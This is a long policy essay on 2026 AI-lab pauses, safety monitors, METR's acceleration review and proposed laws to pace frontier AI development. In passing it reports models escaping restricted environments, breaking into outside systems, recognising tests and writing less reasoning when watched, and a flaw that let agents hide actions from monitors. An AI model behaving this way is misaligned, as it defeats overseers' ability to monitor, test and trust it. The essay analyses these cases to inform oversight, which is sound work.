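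OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not quantify either. It estimated that the automated monitors that now inspect its most capable models' tool use need roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models themselves. A rival with the same chips that skipped this monitoring could run its models about 20 percent more. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot rule it out within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity.

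The monitoring is better evidence of a change in conduct than the two-week pause. A developer can later make up the time lost in a short pause, but it pays for the monitors as long as they run and could save money at any time by switching them off.

OpenAI released Astra in September despite the pause. According to Rodriguez, researchers running the safety tests found that about half the time, the model recognised that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. When they told it that somebody was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The researchers told OpenAI before the release that they could not determine whether Astra was safe.

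OpenAI did halt the rollout of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to a timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the new model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. This decision came closer than the August pause to the power that steering requires. But it cost OpenAI less than it might seem, because the company could go on selling the earlier version of Astra and lost only the extra revenue that the new version would have brought.

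A second training pause began on 20 September, when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models and tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

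The pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

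Outsiders have confirmed the accidents more thoroughly than OpenAI's restraint. Hugging Face detected the July attack itself, and METR and Redwood investigated it. The public has mainly OpenAI's own account of how long the pauses lasted and what work stopped.

One result of the September pause reached beyond OpenAI. The company's agents discovered that attackers could exploit Brotli, a data compression tool widely used on the web, to run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's maintainers had removed the underlying fault from the source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them about the danger. This is a small example of a delay steering a technology, although OpenAI might have found the flaw without stopping its training.

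### Anthropic's summer pause and Meta's delay

In April, before the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. Pretraining researchers also took on security tasks, and product teams stopped developing new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work.

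In the summer Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered outside systems during security tests. It suspended some of these tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Anthropic reported both measures again in the October prospectus for its share listing, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. A prospectus is the company's own account, but a false statement in one can bring legal penalties, so it deserves more trust than a blog post.

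Anthropic's measures look much like OpenAI's. The company built a system that scans a model's actions, blocks anything resembling an escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they welcomed the new controls and pauses at both companies, though some thought more was needed. Axios observed that neither company was stopping.

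Meta is a weaker example. Its Muse model broke into another company's systems during a security test, which Meta blamed on a misconfiguration. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company had delayed the launch of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while arguing that companies already hold back when they have reason to, which implied that the industry did not need to coordinate a general slowdown. Outsiders do not know how long Meta waited or what it changed in the meantime, so they cannot tell whether it was showing restraint or delaying a product that was not ready.

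### The announcement of 30 November

Anthropic made its most detailed commitments on 30 November, in Amodei's second essay on pacing. It postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment (how far it behaves as people intend). Amodei said no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. He promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the company's progress by January.

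The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 others were now joining them, including some of the company's senior technical leaders. Anthropic set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and began to replace outside software with its own. It also began to check, before adopting a major change to a model's algorithms, whether people could still monitor the model after the change.

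Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is large but hard to interpret without knowing how many of the issues were serious. Amodei described the scale as typical of what AI tools are finding across the industry, which suggests that rivals that have not made the same effort may have thousands of unfixed issues.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse. Amodei wrote that setbacks in launching models internally and commercially had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company kept its existing models on the market and continued smaller-scale research, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Anthropic had released updated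 versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement.

Under the remaining measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

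### What six weeks cost

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because, by his estimate, only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is nearly half of Anthropic's lead. Six weeks is a little under a quarter of a six-month lead over Chinese developers and about an eighth of a twelve-month one.

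These fractions probably overstate what Anthropic gives up. Its researchers can keep running small experiments while they wait and use what they learn in the model they eventually train. The fractions also apply only if Anthropic is ahead. If it is level with a competitor, the delay puts it six weeks behind, and in a market where customers find it hard to switch suppliers, that could hurt it more than losing part of a lead.

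The loss of revenue is just as uncertain, but a rough upper estimate is possible. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter. If growth continued at that rate, depended entirely on new models, and was delayed by the full six weeks, revenue at any later date would be about 16 percent lower than without the delay, or roughly $2.7 billion lower in a quarter the size of the third. The actual loss should be much smaller, since Anthropic is still selling its existing models and winning customers for them. It also had $131 billion on hand, so it could afford even the larger loss.

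Share prices do not show whether restraint was costly. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Investors valued it at $2 trillion on the first day and at about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report, the shares fell below their offer price of $83 in the week before the essay and rose about 8 percent to $98.85 on the morning it appeared.

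That rise may not mean that investors thought the delay cost nothing. Anthropic had already told them in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and had warned that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. Tech Trenches also points out that a major index was adding the stock that day, which obliged funds that follow the index to buy it.

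The prospectus supports Anthropic's case by showing that the company had decided on a delay at least five weeks before the essay, and had told investors so while asking for their money. But it also weakens the claim that the delay was a sacrifice for the public, because its stated purpose was to protect model weights and intellectual property from theft. A stolen model could be dangerous, but it would also be an enormous commercial loss, so a purely selfish company might have made the same choice. The essay adds work on alignment, which is harder to explain by self-interest.

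As Tech Trenches objects, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to resume. The blog also complains that every warning from the company this year came close to a product launch or a financing event, though it admits it cannot prove anyone planned this. The timing is weak evidence of a plan because there were so many launches this year. The lack of a test for resuming matters more. Under the policy that Anthropic dropped in February, outsiders could at least have asked whether the required safeguards were in place. In January, the company's new shareholders will want Amodei to be satisfied with its security, and outsiders will have only his judgment to go on.

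### Is a fortnight long enough?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He assumes there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point at which Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. If progress stopped completely during each wait, the rule would delay that point by 84 days (6 × 14). He considers six generations a generous assumption, and there may be fewer.

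The real gain could be smaller still, because Anthropic's researchers will keep using the previous model while they wait for the new one. If the new model would double their research speed, they would get 7 days' worth of its work done with the old model during a 14-day wait. Each wait would then delay them by 7 days, or 42 days over six generations. If the new model would make them only 20 percent faster, each wait would delay them by a little over 2 days, and all six by a total of 14.

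A fixed 14-day wait matters more as the time between generations shrinks. If Anthropic needs six months to produce a new model, adding 14 days makes little difference. If a model could build its successor in two days, the wait would lengthen each cycle to 16 days, eight times as long. However fast the models became, at most 26 generations a year could contribute to the next, compared with four to six under the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the law. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays his comparison of the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. On this reading, the rule is meant for a process that has barely begun, so its small effect today doesn't show how well it would work later.

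Häggström's estimate allows for that, since he is describing the period after self-improvement takes off, and 84 days would still be very little time. The rule's main benefit would have to come from what people do with each fortnight. Two weeks may be enough to discover that a model is trying to sabotage its tests, but probably not to find out why, retrain the model and check that the repair worked.

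Amodei replies that the wait is "a first small step" and that the company may lengthen it. He published the measures in the hope that they would help others. A working example could help anyone writing a law, because Anthropic will already have had to decide which research counts as making models more capable, find out how much the wait slows its staff, and notice how they get round it. Safety frameworks also began as one company's policy and later made their way into legislation.

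But a precedent can also set expectations too low. A competitor that adopted a 14-day wait could claim to match the most careful company in the industry, and a legislator looking for a compromise might settle on a wait closer to 14 days than to 90. The reply is an adequate answer to Häggström only if somebody lengthens the wait, and Anthropic has not said what would lead it to do so.

It is also unclear whether anyone will check. Tech Trenches points out that the company itself draws the line between capability research and exempt safety work, and the essay does not mention anyone logging which jobs used the new model. METR's staff inside Anthropic could presumably check this if the company agreed.

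Häggström's deeper objection is that Amodei recommends a longer wait for everyone but will not adopt it alone. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. He supports a position its advocates call "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The principle is sound if Anthropic is the only source of danger, but Anthropic can answer that a less careful rival might build dangerous AI first.

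That defence is a stronger argument against stopping altogether than against waiting longer. By the reasoning above, if a new model doubles the speed of research, waiting 60 to 90 days sets the company back by 30 to 45 days. Anthropic has just accepted a delay of about that length in pretraining and survived, but a longer wait would set it back by that much with every frontier model, not just once.

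There is also a commercial reason for keeping the wait short. thezvi takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. He also took it as confirmation that Anthropic would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own. The measures announced a month later show that this last claim was too strong, but a 14-day limit on the process the company considers essential to its survival is about as mild as such a limit could be.

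### What rivals matched

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded within hours of Amodei's essay by proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers could raise these limits as safety methods improve. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, their essay does not specify where to set the first limit, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The essay proposed a standard for the whole industry but no matching delay or waiting period.

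OpenAI did make one concrete commitment, to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word in a text. Publishing these figures puts OpenAI at a disadvantage, because competitors can learn something from them. The figures could also help with a problem OpenAI raised in the essay, that a company slowing down alone cannot tell whether others are doing the same. Amodei welcomed the commitment. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures.

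The summer's measures resemble one another more closely. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some reinforcement learning, isolated their research systems from the internet and built monitors that can interrupt a model. The dates suggest that both companies were responding to similar trouble with similar systems, and they might well have taken these precautions even if neither had been watching the other. Anthropic started moving engineers in April, before most of the public incidents. OpenAI paused after its own agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed its pause after finding intrusions by its own models.

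Google was the main exception. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in September that Amodei's first essay pointed towards the "right path forward". Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to a news article republished by Freedom Bunker. It claimed that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding ability. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

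Google had reason for caution too. In September it disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a security test in May, and KTVU notes that Google disclosed this only after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*. Google released four models in five weeks, and it may have tested each one thoroughly and found it safe. But the releases meant that customers who wanted a new frontier model in the autumn of 2026 could get one while OpenAI was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic was postponing its next model.

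### Whether the field slowed down

The best outside measurement of pace comes from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They reported that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. About 80 percent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. According to Tech Trenches' summary of the findings, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR considered what it learned from staff very hard to interpret.

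Progress at Anthropic accelerated during a year in which it moved engineers to security and paused some of its training, though it might have accelerated more without those measures. The acceleration also limits how much the six-week delay could achieve. If a company stops for six weeks and then works at twice its former speed, it will catch up within six weeks of restarting to where it would have been at the old speed without the delay. A single pause does little to slow a process that keeps getting faster, which is one reason Amodei now wants limits that apply repeatedly.

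Restraint by leading developers could still slow those behind them. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis by the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, copy proven ways of saving computing power and read published research. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have about six months' less progress to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

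This means restraint could affect the whole field, and it weakens the common argument that China would overtake a slower America. But the estimate assumes that all the American leaders slow down together. If Anthropic alone holds back its next model, Chinese developers and everyone else can still study Google's latest one. The pauses of 2026 changed how OpenAI and Anthropic work, and some of their precautions spread or arose at both companies. There is no good evidence yet that the pauses changed how soon anyone will have more powerful AI, or what kind it will be.

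## Rules and agreements that bind competitors

A rule that also covered Google would have left customers with no new frontier model to switch to while OpenAI and Anthropic held theirs back. Anthropic would also have given up less by holding back, because its rivals would have lost the same six weeks.

In the earlier example of a long delay, the careful developer cut its own risk to 4 percent by waiting alone, but the total risk rose to 17.6 percent because the developer would probably no longer be first. If a rule makes the rival wait too, the developer keeps its 50 percent chance of being first. If the rival also uses the time to cut its own risk from 20 percent to 15, the total falls to 9.5 percent. A developer that can change little alone may therefore have a good deal of influence over the technology by helping to get such a rule adopted, provided its rivals obey it.

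### When trust is enough

Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, they earn 4 each, and if both race, they earn 2 each. A company that slows down alone earns 0. Their choices depend on how much a company can earn by racing alone.

If racing alone earns 3 and slowing down together earns 4, neither company wants to cheat a rival that has slowed down. Each is only afraid of slowing down alone. Let *p* be the chance that the rival slows down. Slowing earns 4*p* on average, and racing earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so slowing is better when *p* is more than two thirds. Inspections can therefore solve the problem without fines if they make each company confident enough that the other will slow down. But a sceptic quoted by Scientific American predicted that Elon Musk "would never slow down", and a company that agrees will race even if it would much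 rather everyone slowed.

If racing alone earns a company 5, confidence that its rival will slow down no longer helps. The company earns 5 instead of 4 by racing against a slow rival, and 2 instead of 0 by racing against a fast one, so it races whatever it expects the rival to do. A penalty of more than 1 for racing removes the temptation to cheat a rival that has slowed down. A penalty of more than 2 makes slowing the better choice whatever the rival does. Between 1 and 2, the companies still need some trust. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, slowing is better only if the rival is more than 50 percent likely to slow as well. If inspectors catch only half of the companies that cheat, the penalty has to be twice as large.

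Inspections can still help in this harder case if companies can react to what inspectors find. Suppose the careful company discovers a quarter of the way through the period that its rival has cheated, and immediately starts racing too. The cheating company earns 5 for a quarter of the period and 2 for the rest, an average of 2.75, which is less than the 4 it would have earned by keeping the agreement. It gains from cheating only if it can hide it for more than two thirds of the period. This calculation fails if a short lead can become permanent, as people fear it could with AI that builds better AI. As that prospect comes closer, a company gains more by racing alone, and companies that could once have relied on trust will need a rule with penalties.

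### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic used to support mainly laws requiring developers to disclose information. In June 2026, according to *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* in The Decoder, Amodei argued that disclosure was no longer enough, because Mythos had shown that frontier models posed real risks to finance, infrastructure and national security. He wanted outside inspections of models before release, as with aircraft, and an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous ones.

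In November he went further and outlined a law with five elements. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them as follows:

1. Companies would assess a frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would also report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release.
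3. Every frontier developer would give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's.
4. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to develop its successors.
5. Regulators could stop companies from training or deploying models above set levels of ability unless safety had improved to match.

The wait and the ability thresholds would limit companies' speed, while assessments, tests and evaluators would mostly make companies more careful at whatever speed they chose. For the thresholds, Amodei prefers to measure what a model can do rather than cap the computing power used to train it. He had argued in September that companies might find limits on computing power easier to evade, according to NDTV Profit. But he leaves the figures to a qualified agency. If the agency chose a level that no model would reach for three years, the thresholds would slow nobody down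 until then.

Amodei also wants the law paired with tighter export controls on chips and limits on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. In a passage that thezvi quotes with approval, he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

thezvi is less sure that the requirements for assessments, tests and evaluators would have teeth. A company that wanted to game a risk report probably could, and Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another for its own use. The power to block a model would make such evasion more costly, but only if the regulator were willing to use it against a company worth a trillion dollars.

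Anthropic's lobbying also casts doubt on the November essay, which says that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. A draft bill from Anthropic that became public in October would have overridden state laws, according to Diario TI, which relays a TechCrunch report. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI claims that the company lobbies for minimal oversight, whatever its essays say. Anthropic may have changed its mind since October, and legislators will be able to tell by which approach its lobbyists support.

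### The 60-to-90-day wait

Companies already use AI to help develop AI. In full recursive self-improvement, a model would build its successor with no human involvement. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei calls this "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company and thinks that today's models cannot do it but near-future models may be able to. *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic's account of the trend, accepts that it might increase the risk of people losing control.

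Under the proposed law, a company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop further frontier models, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days. The company could use the model for safety work during the wait, so its researchers would have two or three months to find out how the model behaves before it influenced the design of the next one.

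Suppose a company takes 180 days to build a new model, and each model halves the time needed to build the next. The company could then build six models in about 354 days, the last of them in less than a week. With a 75-day wait after each of the first five, it would need about 729 days if it stopped capability research during every wait. It would lose less time if its researchers kept working with an older model, as the proposal allows. As with the 14-day wait, the effect is greatest on the last few models.

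But the wait limits only how often one generation can help build the next, not how much better each generation is, so companies might make each advance as large as they could. This is a good reason to combine the wait with capability thresholds. A loose definition of "much more capable" would also let a company avoid the wait by training a series of slightly better models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, raises the more basic question of what counts as AI-driven self-improvement.

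### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the source of the estimate that Anthropic's pace of improvement has roughly doubled. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's models had improved before and after October 2025, using the company's own index of benchmark scores. Since then, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

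METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the company's speedup. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If that is right and the causes simply add up, everything else would have raised the pace to only about 1.2 times its former level.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it may also exaggerate the real improvement, because progress may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison and the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls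 as very weak evidence, since employees put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity is not the same as the whole company's pace.

METR did not find full recursive self-improvement at Anthropic, because researchers still run the work and use AI mostly as an assistant. However, METR saw signs that models would soon contribute more on their own. It also found no major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion.

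METR's findings are also relevant to who should decide when a wait begins. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also said that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A company that decides for itself when it has crossed such a threshold can easily decide late, even in good faith.

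A regulator would need access to evidence that the public cannot see. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, admitted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, publishing the evidence for a slowdown could speed up Anthropic's rivals. A government agency could avoid this problem by examining the evidence in confidence.

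### What is already in force

Several rules and agreements existed by the end of 2026, but none set a limit on the pace of development.

| Measure | Does it bind developers? | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | No | Safeguards, such as internal controls and outside auditors |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Yes, in New York from January 2027 | Mainly disclosure of safety plans and serious incidents |
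| EU AI Act | Yes, for models on the European market | Safeguards and disclosure, with a power to restrict or withdraw models |
| US–China channel on AI incidents | No, it connects the two governments | Communication after something goes wrong |

The heads of six technology companies signed the Accord, which the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes as voluntary. The Accord may make the companies trust one another a little more, but it does not penalize a company that races ahead.

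SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes a formerly voluntary promise enforceable. But the developer writes the framework, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about eight minutes. The fine might embarrass a company, but it would offset little of the profit from reaching the market a month early.

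The European Union has more power. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, not far below the highest plausible cost of its six-week delay. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. This could delay a release, but it would not stop a company from training a more capable model in the United States and using it internally, which is where recursive self-improvement would happen.

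The channel with China came out of Trump's September summit with Xi Jinping. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to hold further talks. Amodei welcomes the channel, which could keep an accident from turning into a military crisis. It could also give each government some practice in judging whether the other tells the truth about its AI, which they would need before either could rely on the other's promise to slow down.

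### Agreements between companies

A company is free to slow down on its own, but it may break the law if it agrees with a competitor to do so. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are particularly hard on agreements to restrict output. A pact between Anthropic and OpenAI to release better models less often would look to their customers much like an agreement to restrict output.

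An agreement between competitors might be illegal even if it is meant to protect the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The court held that an industry cannot defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

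Antitrust law is strict about agreements between competitors partly because a court may find it hard to tell whether an agreement to go slowly protects the public or the companies that made it. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the country's four largest carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced exhaust pollution, and they settled without admitting the charge.

Companies have more freedom to cooperate in other ways. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a shared safety standard against its harms instead of condemning it outright. Competitors can also lobby together for a law that would slow them all down, even if a private agreement with the same terms would be illegal.

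In September Amodei suggested that governments bring companies together and grant limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit. A law that set the pace of development would need no exemption, because companies would be obeying the government rather than making agreements with rivals. OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence relies on standards that companies agree among themselves and gives government no specific role, so it may be more open to an antitrust challenge.

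### How the ozone treaty changed an industry

The treaty that protects the ozone layer shows that rules can redirect an industry whose product is already entrenched. By the early 1970s, manufacturers were using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and aerosol cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, but other uses kept growing.

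In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They soon agreed to end nearly all of it by 1996. Developing countries had more time, and richer countries helped them pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

The Montreal Protocol made staying outside less profitable, because members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined. It also let members tighten the limits on existing chemicals as the evidence improved, without negotiating a new treaty each time. Collingridge would have approved, since this made the original decision easy to correct.

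Substitutes for CFCs made the treaty much easier to accept, but their development depended partly on the prospect of regulation. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had cut back its search for alternatives around 1980, when new limits looked unlikely. In 1986, with an international agreement in prospect, it acknowledged that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. A company that had already worked on substitutes could hope to profit from a rule that made everyone buy them.

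The same thing often happens with pollution that scientists understand well. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, supporters of controls tend to lose the first round or two, then win as the harm grows and innovators show that a remedy is feasible at moderate cost. The article adds that regulators can safely act late only if natural systems tolerate the damage without suddenly collapsing first. Some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too.

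The CFC treaty is a better precedent for rules about the design of AI than for rules about its pace. People kept their refrigerators, and the treaty changed only the coolant inside them. A law requiring developers to build models that people can reliably monitor would be similar, as long as those models worked about as well as others. Under a slowdown, customers would have to go without something better for a time, and no substitute would make up for that. A slowdown could still create a market for safety research if companies had to prove that a model was safe before releasing it, much as the limits on CFCs gave DuPont a reason to look for alternatives.

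### When governments race too

A national law binds a country's own companies, but foreign ones can carry on. Trump has refused a slowdown for this reason. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026) quotes him as saying the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". His administration has preferred to encourage companies to police themselves.

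The Chinese government has not offered to slow down either. It supports international cooperation on AI in principle, and in 2025 it proposed a world organisation for it. But the Global Times, whose editorials are not official statements of policy, accused Amodei of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", according to Alberto. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei's plan combines cooperation on safety with export controls meant to keep China behind. Since 2023, China has required its own developers to register public chatbots and submit them to security reviews, but these rules mostly concern content and safeguards rather than the speed of development.

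In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He calls this idea the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it assumes a lead will last, regulation slows innovation, and getting ahead makes a country safer. He replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months, so a country would be giving up lasting protection for a short advantage. He adds that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that abandoning oversight makes it easier for a country's enemies to obtain dangerous tools and more likely that its own developers will deploy a system they cannot control.

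His point about short leads is persuasive, but a government could draw the opposite conclusion from it. If China is only a few months behind, even a short American delay might let it catch up. The right conclusion depends on whether a few months' lead would matter much, and on whether Chinese developers would also slow down with less American work to copy.

Abiri's argument that good regulation need not slow innovation supports the tests, incident reports and evaluators in Amodei's plan, which may take little time. It cannot support the 60-to-90-day wait in the same way, because the wait is meant to slow companies down. Amodei needs his separate argument to justify the wait, which is that America has a large enough lead to give up some of it for precautions.

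Governments may be able to agree on other limits before they agree to slow AI development. NDTV Profit reports that Amodei imagines four levels of international agreement. Countries would start by banning especially dangerous uses of AI, such as designing biological weapons, and then require safety assessments before release. After that they might limit AI's ability to improve itself, and finally restrict the general pace of development. He thinks the earlier steps are more achievable. That seems right, since a government loses little by banning something it does not want its own citizens to do, but could lose a military advantage if it accepted a limit on pace and the other side cheated.

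### Who should set the pace

Companies that already lead a field may welcome rules that newcomers would struggle to meet. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, claims that if rules cover only developers rich enough to hire many lawyers, the leading companies will write those rules and keep everyone else out. But rules that cover only the largest developers exempt most newcomers. Anthropic's June proposal would apply to companies that train models using more than a certain amount of computation and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

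The duties would put a smaller company at a disadvantage once it grew large enough to qualify. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 10 percent of it on compliance, while Anthropic would spend less than 0.1 percent of its revenue at the current rate. Legislators could reduce this disadvantage by phasing in the duties as a company grows.

A speed limit could help or hurt the leading companies, depending on its wording. If developers had to wait whenever a model was much better than their own last one, a company trying to catch up would have to wait as often as the leader, and the ranking might not change. If they had to wait only when a model went beyond everyone else's, followers could keep going while the leader waited. The leading companies would give up some of their advantage under this second rule, so whether they support it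 is a better test of their sincerity than whether they support regulation in general.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting Amodei set the terms at all. He believes Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions first, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share listing. He also argues that Amodei supports only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring its rivals to adopt tests and audits that it already uses.

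Writing in September about a plan that relied heavily on voluntary commitments, Karpf argued that supervisors inside banks are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He expected AI companies to capture their evaluators without that backing, and compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron's accounts and failed to expose its fraud. Amodei's November proposal partly addresses this objection by making evaluators compulsory and giving regulators the power to stop a model. Karpf's worry about pay remains, because an evaluator who earns a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn will eventually be tempted to apply for a job at the company.

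Karpf is largely right about standing. Amodei has expert knowledge of frontier AI and every right to propose a law, but nobody elected him, and many of the people who would bear the risks of his decisions have never used his products. He seems to accept this, since he would let a public agency set the thresholds. Le Pogam sees danger in that too, and complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off. A legislature could limit that danger by requiring the agency to publish its reasons and allowing companies to appeal to a court.

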